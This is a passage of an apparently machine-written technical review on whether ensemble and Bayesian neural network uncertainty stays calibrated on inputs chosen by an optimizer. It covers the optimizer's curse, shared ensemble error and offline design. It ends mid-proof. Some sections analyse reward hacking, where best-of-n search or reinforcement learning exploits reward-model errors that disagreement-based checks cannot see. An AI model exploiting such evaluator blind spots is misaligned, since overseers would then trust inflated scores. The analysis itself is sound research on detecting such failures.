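# Calibration of ensemble and Bayesian neural network uncertainty on inputs chosen by an optimizer

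## What do neural networks report about their own errors, and what is a calibrated report?

A neural network that predicts a number can also estimate how wrong that number may be. The usual method is to make several predictions for the same input, using several networks or random variants of one network, and measure how much they differ. Engineers use these estimates to decide when to trust a prediction and to keep automated searches away from actions or designs for which the network had little data.

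A robot planner shows why the second use is harder than the first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) controlled the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. Their *learned dynamics model* was a set of five networks that predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. At every time step, the planner draws many candidate action sequences, runs each through the networks, adds up the predicted reward, and draws new candidates close to those that scored well. It then executes the first action of the best sequence. With an eighth of the data, this method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), matched Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns without a dynamics model.

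The five networks are a *surrogate*, a model learned from data that an optimizer uses in place of the true objective or environment. An action sequence can score highest because it is good or because the networks overrate it. Reaching a high predicted score through the surrogate's errors is *model exploitation*, and the uncertainty estimate is supposed to guard against it. Researchers mostly check uncertainty estimates on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the training data, but a planner's choices are *optimizer-selected inputs*, which an optimizer picks because the surrogate scores them highly. It is an open question whether an estimate that passes the usual check is still reliable on these inputs, and what one has to add if it isn't.

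### Four ways to get an uncertainty

The *deep ensemble* is the easiest to describe. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) on the same task from different random starting weights, shuffling the data differently for each. Network $m$ has two outputs for an input $x$, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. Training minimizes

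$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)},$$

which is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcome $y$ under a Gaussian with that mean and variance. A small variance makes every miss expensive. A large one costs something through the logarithm even when the prediction is right.

To predict, one averages the $M$ Gaussians and takes the mean and variance of the mixture:

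$$\mu_*(x)=\frac1M\sum_m \mu_m(x),\qquad \sigma_*^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2(x)+\mu_m^2(x)\right)-\mu_*^2(x).$$

Rearranging the variance splits it into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2(x)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average noise variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\left(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\right)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The average noise variance estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself, which more data would not remove. Disagreement estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge. Chua and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data, and that a network's variance output takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. Disagreement is therefore the only part of the formula that a planner could use to detect unfamiliar inputs.

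Suppose five networks predict rewards of 98, 100, 100, 101 and 101, each with a noise variance of 4. The mean prediction is 100, and the disagreement, which is the variance of the predictions, is 1.2. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 5.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the true reward is 80, all five predictions are about 20 too high, and nothing in the calculation reveals this. The *shared error* is the part of the error that all members have in common, so it remains after averaging and does not add to the disagreement.

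Unlike this recipe, PETS trains each network on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt, because each network sees only about 63% of the distinct data points and random starting weights already made the networks different enough. PETS also has to carry uncertainty through whole trajectories, so it runs 20 simulated copies of the robot through the model. In one variant, each copy stays with the same network throughout. The variance among copies that share a network is then aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic.

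*Bayesian neural networks* arrive at a similar output from probability theory. Instead of one fixed set of weights $w$, such a network has a probability distribution over weights. One starts from a prior $p(w)$, and the data $\mathcal D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)$. The prediction averages over everything that the posterior leaves possible:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

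No one can compute this integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Practitioners instead draw a finite number of weight settings from an approximation to the posterior, run the network once with each, and compute a mean and a spread as for an ensemble. The methods differ in where the weight settings come from.

In the variational approach they come from a simple distribution that training fits to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give every weight its own Gaussian, so that the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one: a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Training minimizes

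$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\right]-\mathbb E_{q(w\mid\theta)}\left[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\right],$$

where $q$ is the fitted distribution, $\theta$ its means and standard deviations, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence term holds $q$ near the prior and the likelihood term pulls it toward weights that fit the data. Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise, scales it by the current standard deviations, adds the current means to get one concrete set of weights, and then moves both means and standard deviations along the gradient.

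*Monte Carlo dropout* needs no new training if the network already uses dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout is usually turned off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same input through the network $T$ times. The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction. The variance is the spread of the outputs plus a constant $\tau^{-1}$ for noise, where $\tau = p\ell^2/(2N\lambda)$ depends on the probability $p$ of keeping a unit, a prior length-scale $\ell$, the number $N$ of training points and the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay. The constant is the same for every input, so only the spread makes the variance differ between inputs. Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training approximately fits a variational distribution to the posterior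 of a deep Gaussian process, which is why they treat the $T$ outputs as posterior samples. An uncertainty estimate can flag a bad prediction but can't correct it. For example, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout gave a senseless value with confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a senseless value with a wide band around it.

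Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior. It simulates a particle moving over the surface of the posterior density, where the particle's position represents the network's weights, and records that position after each long run. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. Given unlimited time, the recorded positions are exact posterior samples. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a small image classifier, with about 70,000 simulation steps per sample. The 720 samples they kept took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They present it as a tool for studying posteriors, not as a practical method, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

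When the output is a class rather than a number, entropy replaces variance. Feng and colleagues write the total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, which is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it is zero when all the sampled networks give the same class probabilities.

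### Calibration

One outcome cannot show whether an uncertainty estimate was right, so calibration is a property of many predictions together. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define it for numerical predictions as follows: the outcome should fall in a 90% interval about 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level. If $F_X$ is the predicted cumulative distribution for input $X$, a sufficient condition is

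$$\mathbb P\left(Y\le F_X^{-1}(p)\right)=p\quad\text{for all } p\in[0,1].$$

*Coverage* is the frequency itself, how often the true value lies inside the interval or above the bound that the model gives.

A forecaster who ignores the input and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but useless. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, with intervals as narrow as calibration allows. They found that Bayesian intervals are often not even calibrated, and proposed a correction that works on any model. If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the correction relabels that quantile as 80%. This lowered the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network on each of eight small datasets. The method's guarantee assumes enough data from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive.

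*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) calls the interval-frequency definition itself flawed. It proposes a definition closer to the one for classifiers, in which the squared errors among all inputs with the same predicted variance should average to that variance. A model that assigns variances at random can have the right overall coverage after recalibration, but it fails this test because its errors are no larger on average where its predicted variance is larger. A model that predicts the same variance for every input passes if that variance equals the average squared error, so passing does not show that the estimate distinguishes inputs with larger expected errors from those with smaller ones.

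An estimate can rank errors well without getting their size right. A correlation coefficient measures the ranking, meaning how far larger uncertainties go with larger errors. Dividing every uncertainty by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but makes calibrated intervals far too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks without variance outputs to predict the release year of songs, and built intervals from the networks' disagreement alone. The 80% intervals held only 20% of the test outcomes. Part of the shortfall arises because disagreement leaves out the noise in the outcome, and networks that also learned the variance were close to calibrated. Still, the result is a reason not to treat disagreement as an error bar. Multiplying the uncertainties by a constant can often fix their scale on typical data, but a constant chosen on one set of inputs may not suit others.

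The same paper led people to adopt ensembles and made them the standard baseline. On ten standard regression datasets, five-member ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and another approximate Bayesian method on log-likelihood, though their average error was slightly worse on some datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, the ensemble's uncertainty rose as it should, while dropout stayed confident on some of the letters. The paper claimed that ensembles give uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks, and that they are simple, run in parallel and need little tuning. However, all the test inputs were held-out examples or examples from other datasets, and none were found by searching over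 the ensemble's own predictions.

### Coverage of what?

"The intervals have 95% coverage" can mean at least three things, and confusing them accounts for a good deal of misplaced trust. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, separate two of them with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Write $C(x)$ for the interval given at input $x$, and $\alpha$ for the permitted failure rate, here 5%. *Marginal* coverage averages over the patients who come in:

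$$\mathbb P\left(Y\in C(X)\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet this standard, provided the older patients make up for it. *Conditional* coverage demands the same rate at each input:

$$\mathbb P\left(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\right)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every } x.$$

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any model, assuming only that new inputs come from the same source as the data. It fits the model on part of the data, collects the absolute errors on the rest, and uses (roughly) their 95th percentile as the half-width of every interval. Without assumptions about the data, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for inputs that vary continuously must produce intervals of infinite expected length, because no finite dataset can rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at exactly the point in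 question. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, and proved that no method does essentially better than giving everyone a 99.5% interval. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) looks for useful targets between marginal and conditional coverage.

An optimizer needs something else again. Let $\hat x$ be the input that maximizes the surrogate's score. The claim that matters is

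$$\mathbb P\left(Y(\hat x)\in C(\hat x)\right)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $Y(\hat x)$ is the true outcome at the chosen input. Marginal coverage does not imply it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the simplest version of the gap: if a laboratory follows up only those candidates whose prediction exceeds a threshold, the coverage among them may fall well below the nominal rate. Even conditional coverage would not be enough. It fixes $x$ in advance and takes the probability over possible training sets, whereas the optimizer sees the model fitted to one particular training set and chooses $x$ afterwards, possibly landing on one of the few points where that model fails.

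Statisticians have begun to target coverage after selection directly. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines *selection-conditional* coverage, which must hold given that a data-dependent rule has picked the unit. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) addresses the case where the model proposes its own inputs. Ordinary *covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In design, the new inputs also depend on the training data, because the model trained on that data proposes them, and this dependence is the "feedback". In practice, however, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that optimize decisions against a fitted model and found none whose intervals accounted for the optimization.

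### Where optimizers meet surrogates

The half-cheetah's setting is planning in a learned dynamics model. The input is a sequence of actions. *Search strength*, meaning how hard the optimizer searches, is the number of sequences the planner compares. After every trial, PETS adds the observed outcome to its training data, so a plan that exploited an error also produces the data to correct it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls PETS the most popular method of its kind and builds its own method on it.

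*Offline reinforcement learning* removes that correction. The learner gets a fixed log of states, actions and rewards and cannot try actions before deployment. In the model-based version, a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) is trained inside a learned dynamics model, sometimes for millions of simulated steps. To discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors, designers subtract an *uncertainty penalty* from the predicted reward $\hat r$, so that the policy maximizes $\hat r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$. Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty at state $s$ and action $a$, and $\lambda$ is a weight the designers choose.

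In offline design the input is an object, such as a protein, a material or an aircraft wing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the standard procedure: fit a surrogate $f_\phi$ to past designs and their measured scores, start from some design $x_0$, and climb,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x f_\phi(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the number of steps sets the search strength. Laboratories that can run new experiments seek out uncertain designs, because measuring them is informative. An offline designer has to avoid them. Kim and colleagues judge that dropout and ensembles still fall short of a robust safeguard here. The benchmark *WingBench* (2026) shows the difficulty in wing design, where the surrogate's errors vary most away from its training data, which is also where optimization pushes.

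The problem also arises with *reward models*, which are networks that score a language model's text. Developers fit a reward model to human judgments of which of two answers is better, then use its score in place of the human's judgment. The optimizer may sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, in which case search strength is $n$. It may instead use reinforcement learning to shift the language model toward high-scoring text, in which case search strength is the distance from the original language model. Checking the result is harder than with a robot or a wing, because the true value is a human judgment, which is expensive to collect and noisy. Experimenters often use a second, larger reward model in place of the human, but that model also makes errors.

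## Why does optimization break an error estimate that is right on average?

An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates will usually end up with a score that is too high, even if each score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their simplest example, in which three alternatives are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate is therefore the one with the largest error, which is 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, this average rises to 1.54.

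The proof takes one line. Write $q_i$ for the true value of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ for its score. Let $\hat\imath$ be the candidate with the highest score and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$s_{\hat\imath}-q_{\hat\imath}\;\ge\; s_{\hat\imath}-q_{i'}\;\ge\; s_{i'}-q_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right one because no candidate scores higher than $\hat\imath$. The last term is the error of a candidate fixed before anyone saw the scores, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more. This argument only requires the errors to be unbiased, not Gaussian or independent.

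How fast the effect grows depends on the distribution of the errors. For $K$ independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected largest error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$ (natural logarithm) and approaches that value slowly as $K$ grows. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four candidates the formula gives 1.67 standard deviations, while the exact figure is 1.03. For 1,000 candidates the formula gives 3.72 and the exact figure is 3.24. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations.

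The bias is worst when all candidates have equal true values, because then the errors alone decide the winner. When one candidate is much better than the rest, it tends to win whatever the errors are, so its score is nearly unbiased. The original paper overstated how much such differences reduce the bias. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation. With three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

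The curse is also weaker when all the candidates share an error. For example, estimates for several plans to develop one oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, and the ranking hardly changes. This correlation between candidates has a very different effect from correlation between the members of an ensemble, which is described below.

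### Noise is not the only source

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, extended the Gaussian formula to every rule for choosing among a finite set of estimates, including rules that look at some results before deciding what to look at next. If $T$ is the choice, $\phi$ the vector of estimates, and no estimate has heavier tails than a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average error of the chosen estimate satisfies

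$$\left|\mathbb E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\right|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

where $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. A choice made without looking at the data has zero information and zero bias. Taking the maximum of $m$ interchangeable estimates uses $\log m$ and gives back the familiar $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Picking at random among the top $m_0$ lowers that to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$.

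$\mu_T$ is the average value the same estimator would give over fresh datasets, which equals the true value only if the estimator is unbiased. A surrogate can make the same error on every dataset, and the bound does not cover that error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example in which a treatment has a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data from random doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a typical error of about 0.06 over random doses, so it passes any ordinary accuracy check. The optimizer picks the highest point of the line, a dose of 1, where the model predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Sample splitting, the standard remedy for the winner's curse,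 does not help here, because fitting to fresh data gives the same line. For the same reason, an ensemble of such lines would show no disagreement.

According to the paper, a cliff at one end of the range is artificial, but real inputs have many dimensions and so offer more places for a small region of large error. The paper also includes a more realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities, using synthetic data in which no assignment can beat a random one. A standard method was used to optimize the assignment against a fitted model and then evaluate the result with the same model. It gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

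### The case in which search does no harm

There is a benchmark in which none of this happens. Let the truth be a draw from a prior distribution, and let the analyst know that prior, know how the data arise from the truth, and compute the posterior exactly. A 95% credible interval $C(x)$ then satisfies, for every input $x$,

$$\mathbb P\left(Y(x)\in C(x)\mid\mathcal D\right)=0.95.$$

The optimizer computes its choice $\hat x$ from the data $\mathcal D$. Once the data are fixed, $\hat x$ is just one particular input, so the statement holds there too:

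$$\mathbb P\left(Y(\hat x)\in C(\hat x)\mid\mathcal D\right)=0.95.$$

The 95% still holds when averaged over datasets. The argument doesn't depend on the number of candidates or the search method, so a million gradient steps do no more harm than a single guess, provided that the search learns about the truth only through the data. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, traces the point to the statistician Philip Dawid, who observed in 1994 that a posterior is already conditioned on all the data and so cannot depend on why someone looked at a particular quantity.

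By the same argument, the posterior mean is not subject to the optimizer's curse. If 1,000 candidates have true values drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each is measured with an independent error of variance one, the highest measurement will be about 4.6. The posterior mean for each candidate is half its measurement, so it is about 2.3 for the winner, which matches the winner's average true value. Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of adjustment as the remedy. Ben-Haim raises a practical objection, asking where the prior and the error distribution come from.

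Priors matter a great deal, and a check on typical cases may not reveal that a prior is wrong. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and measured each with noise of standard deviation one. A standard significance procedure then selected the 932 measurements largest in absolute value. With the prior that had generated the effects, 95% intervals covered 95.3% of the 932 selected effects. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, the intervals covered 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Recalibrating on typical cases could not have helped, because the flat-prior intervals were already calibrated on them.

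The guarantee also holds only on average over truths drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) agrees with Yekutieli that selection does not change the inference when each case brings a new draw of the unknown quantity, but that an adjustment is needed when the quantity stays fixed while the data vary. An exact posterior therefore does not guarantee 95% coverage over repeated datasets from one fixed wing-design problem. Coverage could be higher or lower, depending on how typical the problem is under the prior.

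Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, list three assumptions behind the standard Bayesian posterior: the prior is worth using, the likelihood is correct, and there is enough computing power for exact inference. They judge that large-scale machine learning often violates all three, and Bayesian neural networks are one of their main examples.

The prior is the hardest of the three premises to justify, because people have hardly any beliefs about the value of one weight among millions, even when they have beliefs about robots or proteins. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, including how those functions behave far from the data, but practitioners seldom choose it for that reason. The likelihood normally assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true relation, apart from noise of a simple form. The straight-line example breaks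 that assumption, and more data make the result worse. A Bayesian who fitted that line with a Gaussian noise term would become certain of the slope and would put the outcome at a dose of 1 within about 0.11 of 0.995. Variational approximations, dropout and small ensembles all replace the exact posterior with something that takes less computation. Exact computation is the only one of the three premises that more computing power can restore.

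### What the members share

Averaging several networks is supposed to leave the optimizer with smaller errors to find. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much it helps for panels of reward models, and the algebra applies to any ensemble that averages its predictions. Let $q(x)$ be the true value of candidate $x$, and let member $j$ of $J$ predict

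$$r_j(x)=q(x)+c(x)+u_j(x).$$

Here $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is the member's own error. Over the candidates, all these errors average zero and are independent of one another. The error of the ensemble mean is $c+\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the members' own errors, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r-q)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

For disagreement, subtract the ensemble mean from one member's prediction. Both $q$ and $c$ cancel, which leaves $u_j-\bar u$. The average disagreement is therefore

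$$\mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

This expression omits the error that all ensemble members share. Disagreement between members measures the part of the error that averaging reduces, so the optimizer mostly exploits the shared error.

It is convenient to rewrite this with the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single member's error and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two members. Then $\operatorname{Var}(c)=\rho\sigma^2$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u)=(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the variance of the mean's error becomes

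$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The *effective ensemble size* $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of members with independent errors that would perform as well as the actual ensemble. It cannot exceed $1/\rho$, no matter how many members one adds.

If five ensemble members each have an error variance of one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the effective ensemble size is 1.09. The mean's error has a variance of 0.92, or a standard deviation of 0.96, so averaging barely reduces the error. The expected disagreement is $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, or a standard deviation of about 0.28. Someone who reads disagreement as an error bar will think the mean is more than three times as accurate as it is. Training 95 more networks would reduce the standard deviation of the mean's error only from 0.96 to 0.95.

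On typical inputs, multiplying the reported 0.28 by a constant 3.4 fixes this. But an optimizer might draw 1,000 independent candidates with equal true values and keep the one with the highest mean prediction. If the errors are Gaussian, that prediction is too high by $3.24\times0.96$, or about 3.1, on average. This is eleven times the error estimated from disagreement and more than three times the corrected estimate.

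Disagreement among ensemble members at the selected input doesn't indicate the mean's error either. For Gaussian errors, $\bar u$ is independent of the differences $u_j-\bar u$, so selecting for a high mean doesn't change the distribution of the disagreement. In this model, a penalty proportional to disagreement is unrelated to the mean's error, whatever multiple the designer chooses.

That conclusion is harsher than users of ensembles expect because, in the model, the variances of $c$ and $u_j$ are each constant across inputs. If both variances instead rise together where data are scarce, ensembles are useful for avoiding risk, because large disagreement marks inputs where the shared error is probably large too. This may well hold for many networks and inputs, but it is an empirical claim, and the shared error cannot be seen in the predictions.

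Afrin and Shihab prove a stronger statement, which does not need Gaussian errors or constant variances. Take any function $h(x)$ that averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true value and subtract it from every member's error:

$$q'(x)=q(x)+h(x),\qquad e_j'(x)=e_j(x)-h(x).$$

Every prediction $r_j(x)$ is the same in both worlds, and so is anything computed from the predictions, including the members' disagreement, their correlations, and the joint distribution of their scores. But the shared error differs by $h$, so no statistic of the predictions can identify it. Telling the two worlds apart requires a measurement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

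An outside measurement has its own errors. If a researcher estimates the members' errors by comparing them with a more expensive judge, whose noise has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the members' errors, the same noise enters every member's estimated error and looks exactly like shared error. It raises the estimated variance of the mean's error by $\tau^2$ but doesn't change the disagreement between members. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625, and the estimate from a judge with noise of variance one was 1.626. Using two judges with independent noise and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors gave 0.623. Two language models are unlikely to have independent noise, though. Also, a judge that makes the same mistake as the ensemble makes the shared error look smaller than it is.

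### A bound for a fixed pool of candidates

The variance of the mean's error also controls how much a limited search can exploit. Let $v$ be a number such that the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$ (the technical term is *sub-Gaussian*). Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

plus any constant offset that applies to all candidates alike. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the overrating is at most $\sqrt{2v\log(K/\delta)}$ plus the same offset.

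The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among all the candidates. Call those errors $z_1,\dots,z_K$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E\max_k z_k\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda z_k}\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$ minimizes the right side and gives the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent of each other.

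For the five-member example with equal true values and independent Gaussian errors, the numbers are:

| Candidates compared | Average overrating of the winner | Upper bound | Standard deviation shown by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.28 |

An overrated candidate can still be a good choice. If the 1,000 true values vary with a standard deviation of one, the winner is overrated by about 2.2, but its true value still averages 2.3, against 3.2 for the best candidate in the pool, so the loss from choosing by the ensemble is 0.9. The theorem also limits this loss to twice the overrating bound, but that limit is 7.1 here, which is too loose to be of much use. The limit was also loose in Afrin and Shihab's simulations: in 120 settings with up to 32 candidates, the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

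If the assumptions held in practice, strong search would be manageable, since the logarithm grows slowly. But managing it requires knowing $v$, which includes the shared error that the ensemble cannot reveal. Measuring the variance is not enough either, because heavy-tailed errors can have a modest variance and still include a few enormous values. The paper adds an audit of real reward models and a certificate that avoids the tail assumption, but both depend on outside measurements of quality.

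### When the search moves the candidates

Sampling $n$ answers from a fixed language model and keeping the highest-scoring one matches the theorem's setting, because the candidates do not depend on the scores. PETS, reinforcement learning and gradient-based design depart from that setting because they use earlier scores to choose the next candidates.

A short calculation shows what changes with the gradient. Write the surrogate as $f(x)=q(x)+e(x)$, truth plus error. A step of size $\eta$ moves the input by $\eta(\nabla q+\nabla e)$, so to first order the error changes by

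$$e(x_{t+1})-e(x_t)\approx\eta\left(\nabla q\cdot\nabla e+\|\nabla e\|^2\right).$$

If the slope of the error is unrelated to the slope of the truth, the first term averages zero, while the second is never negative. Each step follows the slope of the error as well as that of the truth, and the gains in error accumulate over steps. For an ensemble, $e$ is $c+\bar u$, and adding members flattens only $\bar u$.

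In high dimensions, an optimizer can find much larger errors than random sampling does. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions, all true values are equal, and the error increases linearly in one direction, with a standard deviation of one over random inputs. The largest error on the sphere is then 10. Gradient ascent leads directly to it, whereas a random search would need more than $10^{21}$ candidates by the formula $\sqrt{2\log K}=10$. Random inputs in this example satisfy the sub-Gaussian assumption, so no test on them would reveal the danger.

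Afrin and Shihab's bound also covers some searches that react to earlier scores. It holds if, given the search history so far, the next candidate's error averages zero and has tails no heavier than before. The gradient example breaks this condition because the average error is not zero after the first step. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeatedly training a policy can break it in the same way, by moving the policy into regions where calibration fails.

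The spread of the errors can also grow as the search leaves the training data, as it does for the wing designs in *WingBench*. Doubling the standard deviation of the error has the same effect on the bound as raising $K$ to the fourth power. The bound is therefore the same for a search over a thousand designs with doubled errors as for one over a trillion designs with the original errors.

Hu and Tang tested how well a simple selection model predicts when a search builds on its own results. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as question classification and grade-school mathematics. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The score on those questions is the surrogate, and accuracy on 600 other questions serves as the true value. With 16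 test questions, the score overstated the gain of versions adopted in the first round by 9.1 percentage points on average. The selection model predicted 9.0, though it missed by several points on individual tasks.

After that, the overstatement was smaller than the model predicted. When a new version replaced one that had itself won an earlier round, it was 5.2 points, compared with a prediction of 9.7. One plausible reason, which the experiment did not isolate, is that the current version's score is partly due to luck, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. The errors still accumulated. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current version's test score was 13.6 points too high relative to the starting instruction, compared with 1.7 points when 256 test questions were used. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias, though a single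 estimate was still off by about 6 points.

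## Does more faithful Bayesian inference give better error estimates away from the data?

Whether a posterior stays calibrated on inputs chosen by an optimizer depends on the prior and the likelihood as well as on how exactly the posterior is computed. Dropout, variational networks and ensembles only approximate the posterior, so some of their error may come from the approximation, and some may remain even with exact computation. Researchers have compared these methods on inputs that are away from the training data but were not chosen by an optimizer. In these comparisons, the approximations make error estimates noticeably worse, especially in small networks. However, the closest approximations to the exact posterior have also done worse than an ordinary network on some shifted data because of the prior.

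### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose an engineer has tested many small propellers and many large ones, but none in between. A sensible error estimate would be wider for the middle sizes. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two of the less compute-intensive methods often cannot produce such an estimate if the network has only one hidden layer.

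Their first theorem is about *mean-field* networks, the variational kind with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The network $f$ must be fully connected, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Suppose that the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both endpoints are, or that the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle and $r$ is closer to that plane than both endpoints are. Then

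$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)]\le\operatorname{Var}[f(p)]+\operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the standard deviation is 1 at both ends, it can be at most 1.41 at $r$, however wide the gap. The limit is tighter for Monte Carlo dropout. In the same kind of network, with dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so it can't exceed the larger of its two endpoint values anywhere on a segment. Neither theorem depends on the prior or the training procedure, so improving those doesn't raise the limits.

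The dropout proof is short. The first-layer weights are fixed, so each hidden unit $i$ receives a fixed linear function $a_i(x)$ of the input, plus a constant. Dropout makes the output weights $w_i$ random and independent of one another, and the variances therefore add:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}[b].$$

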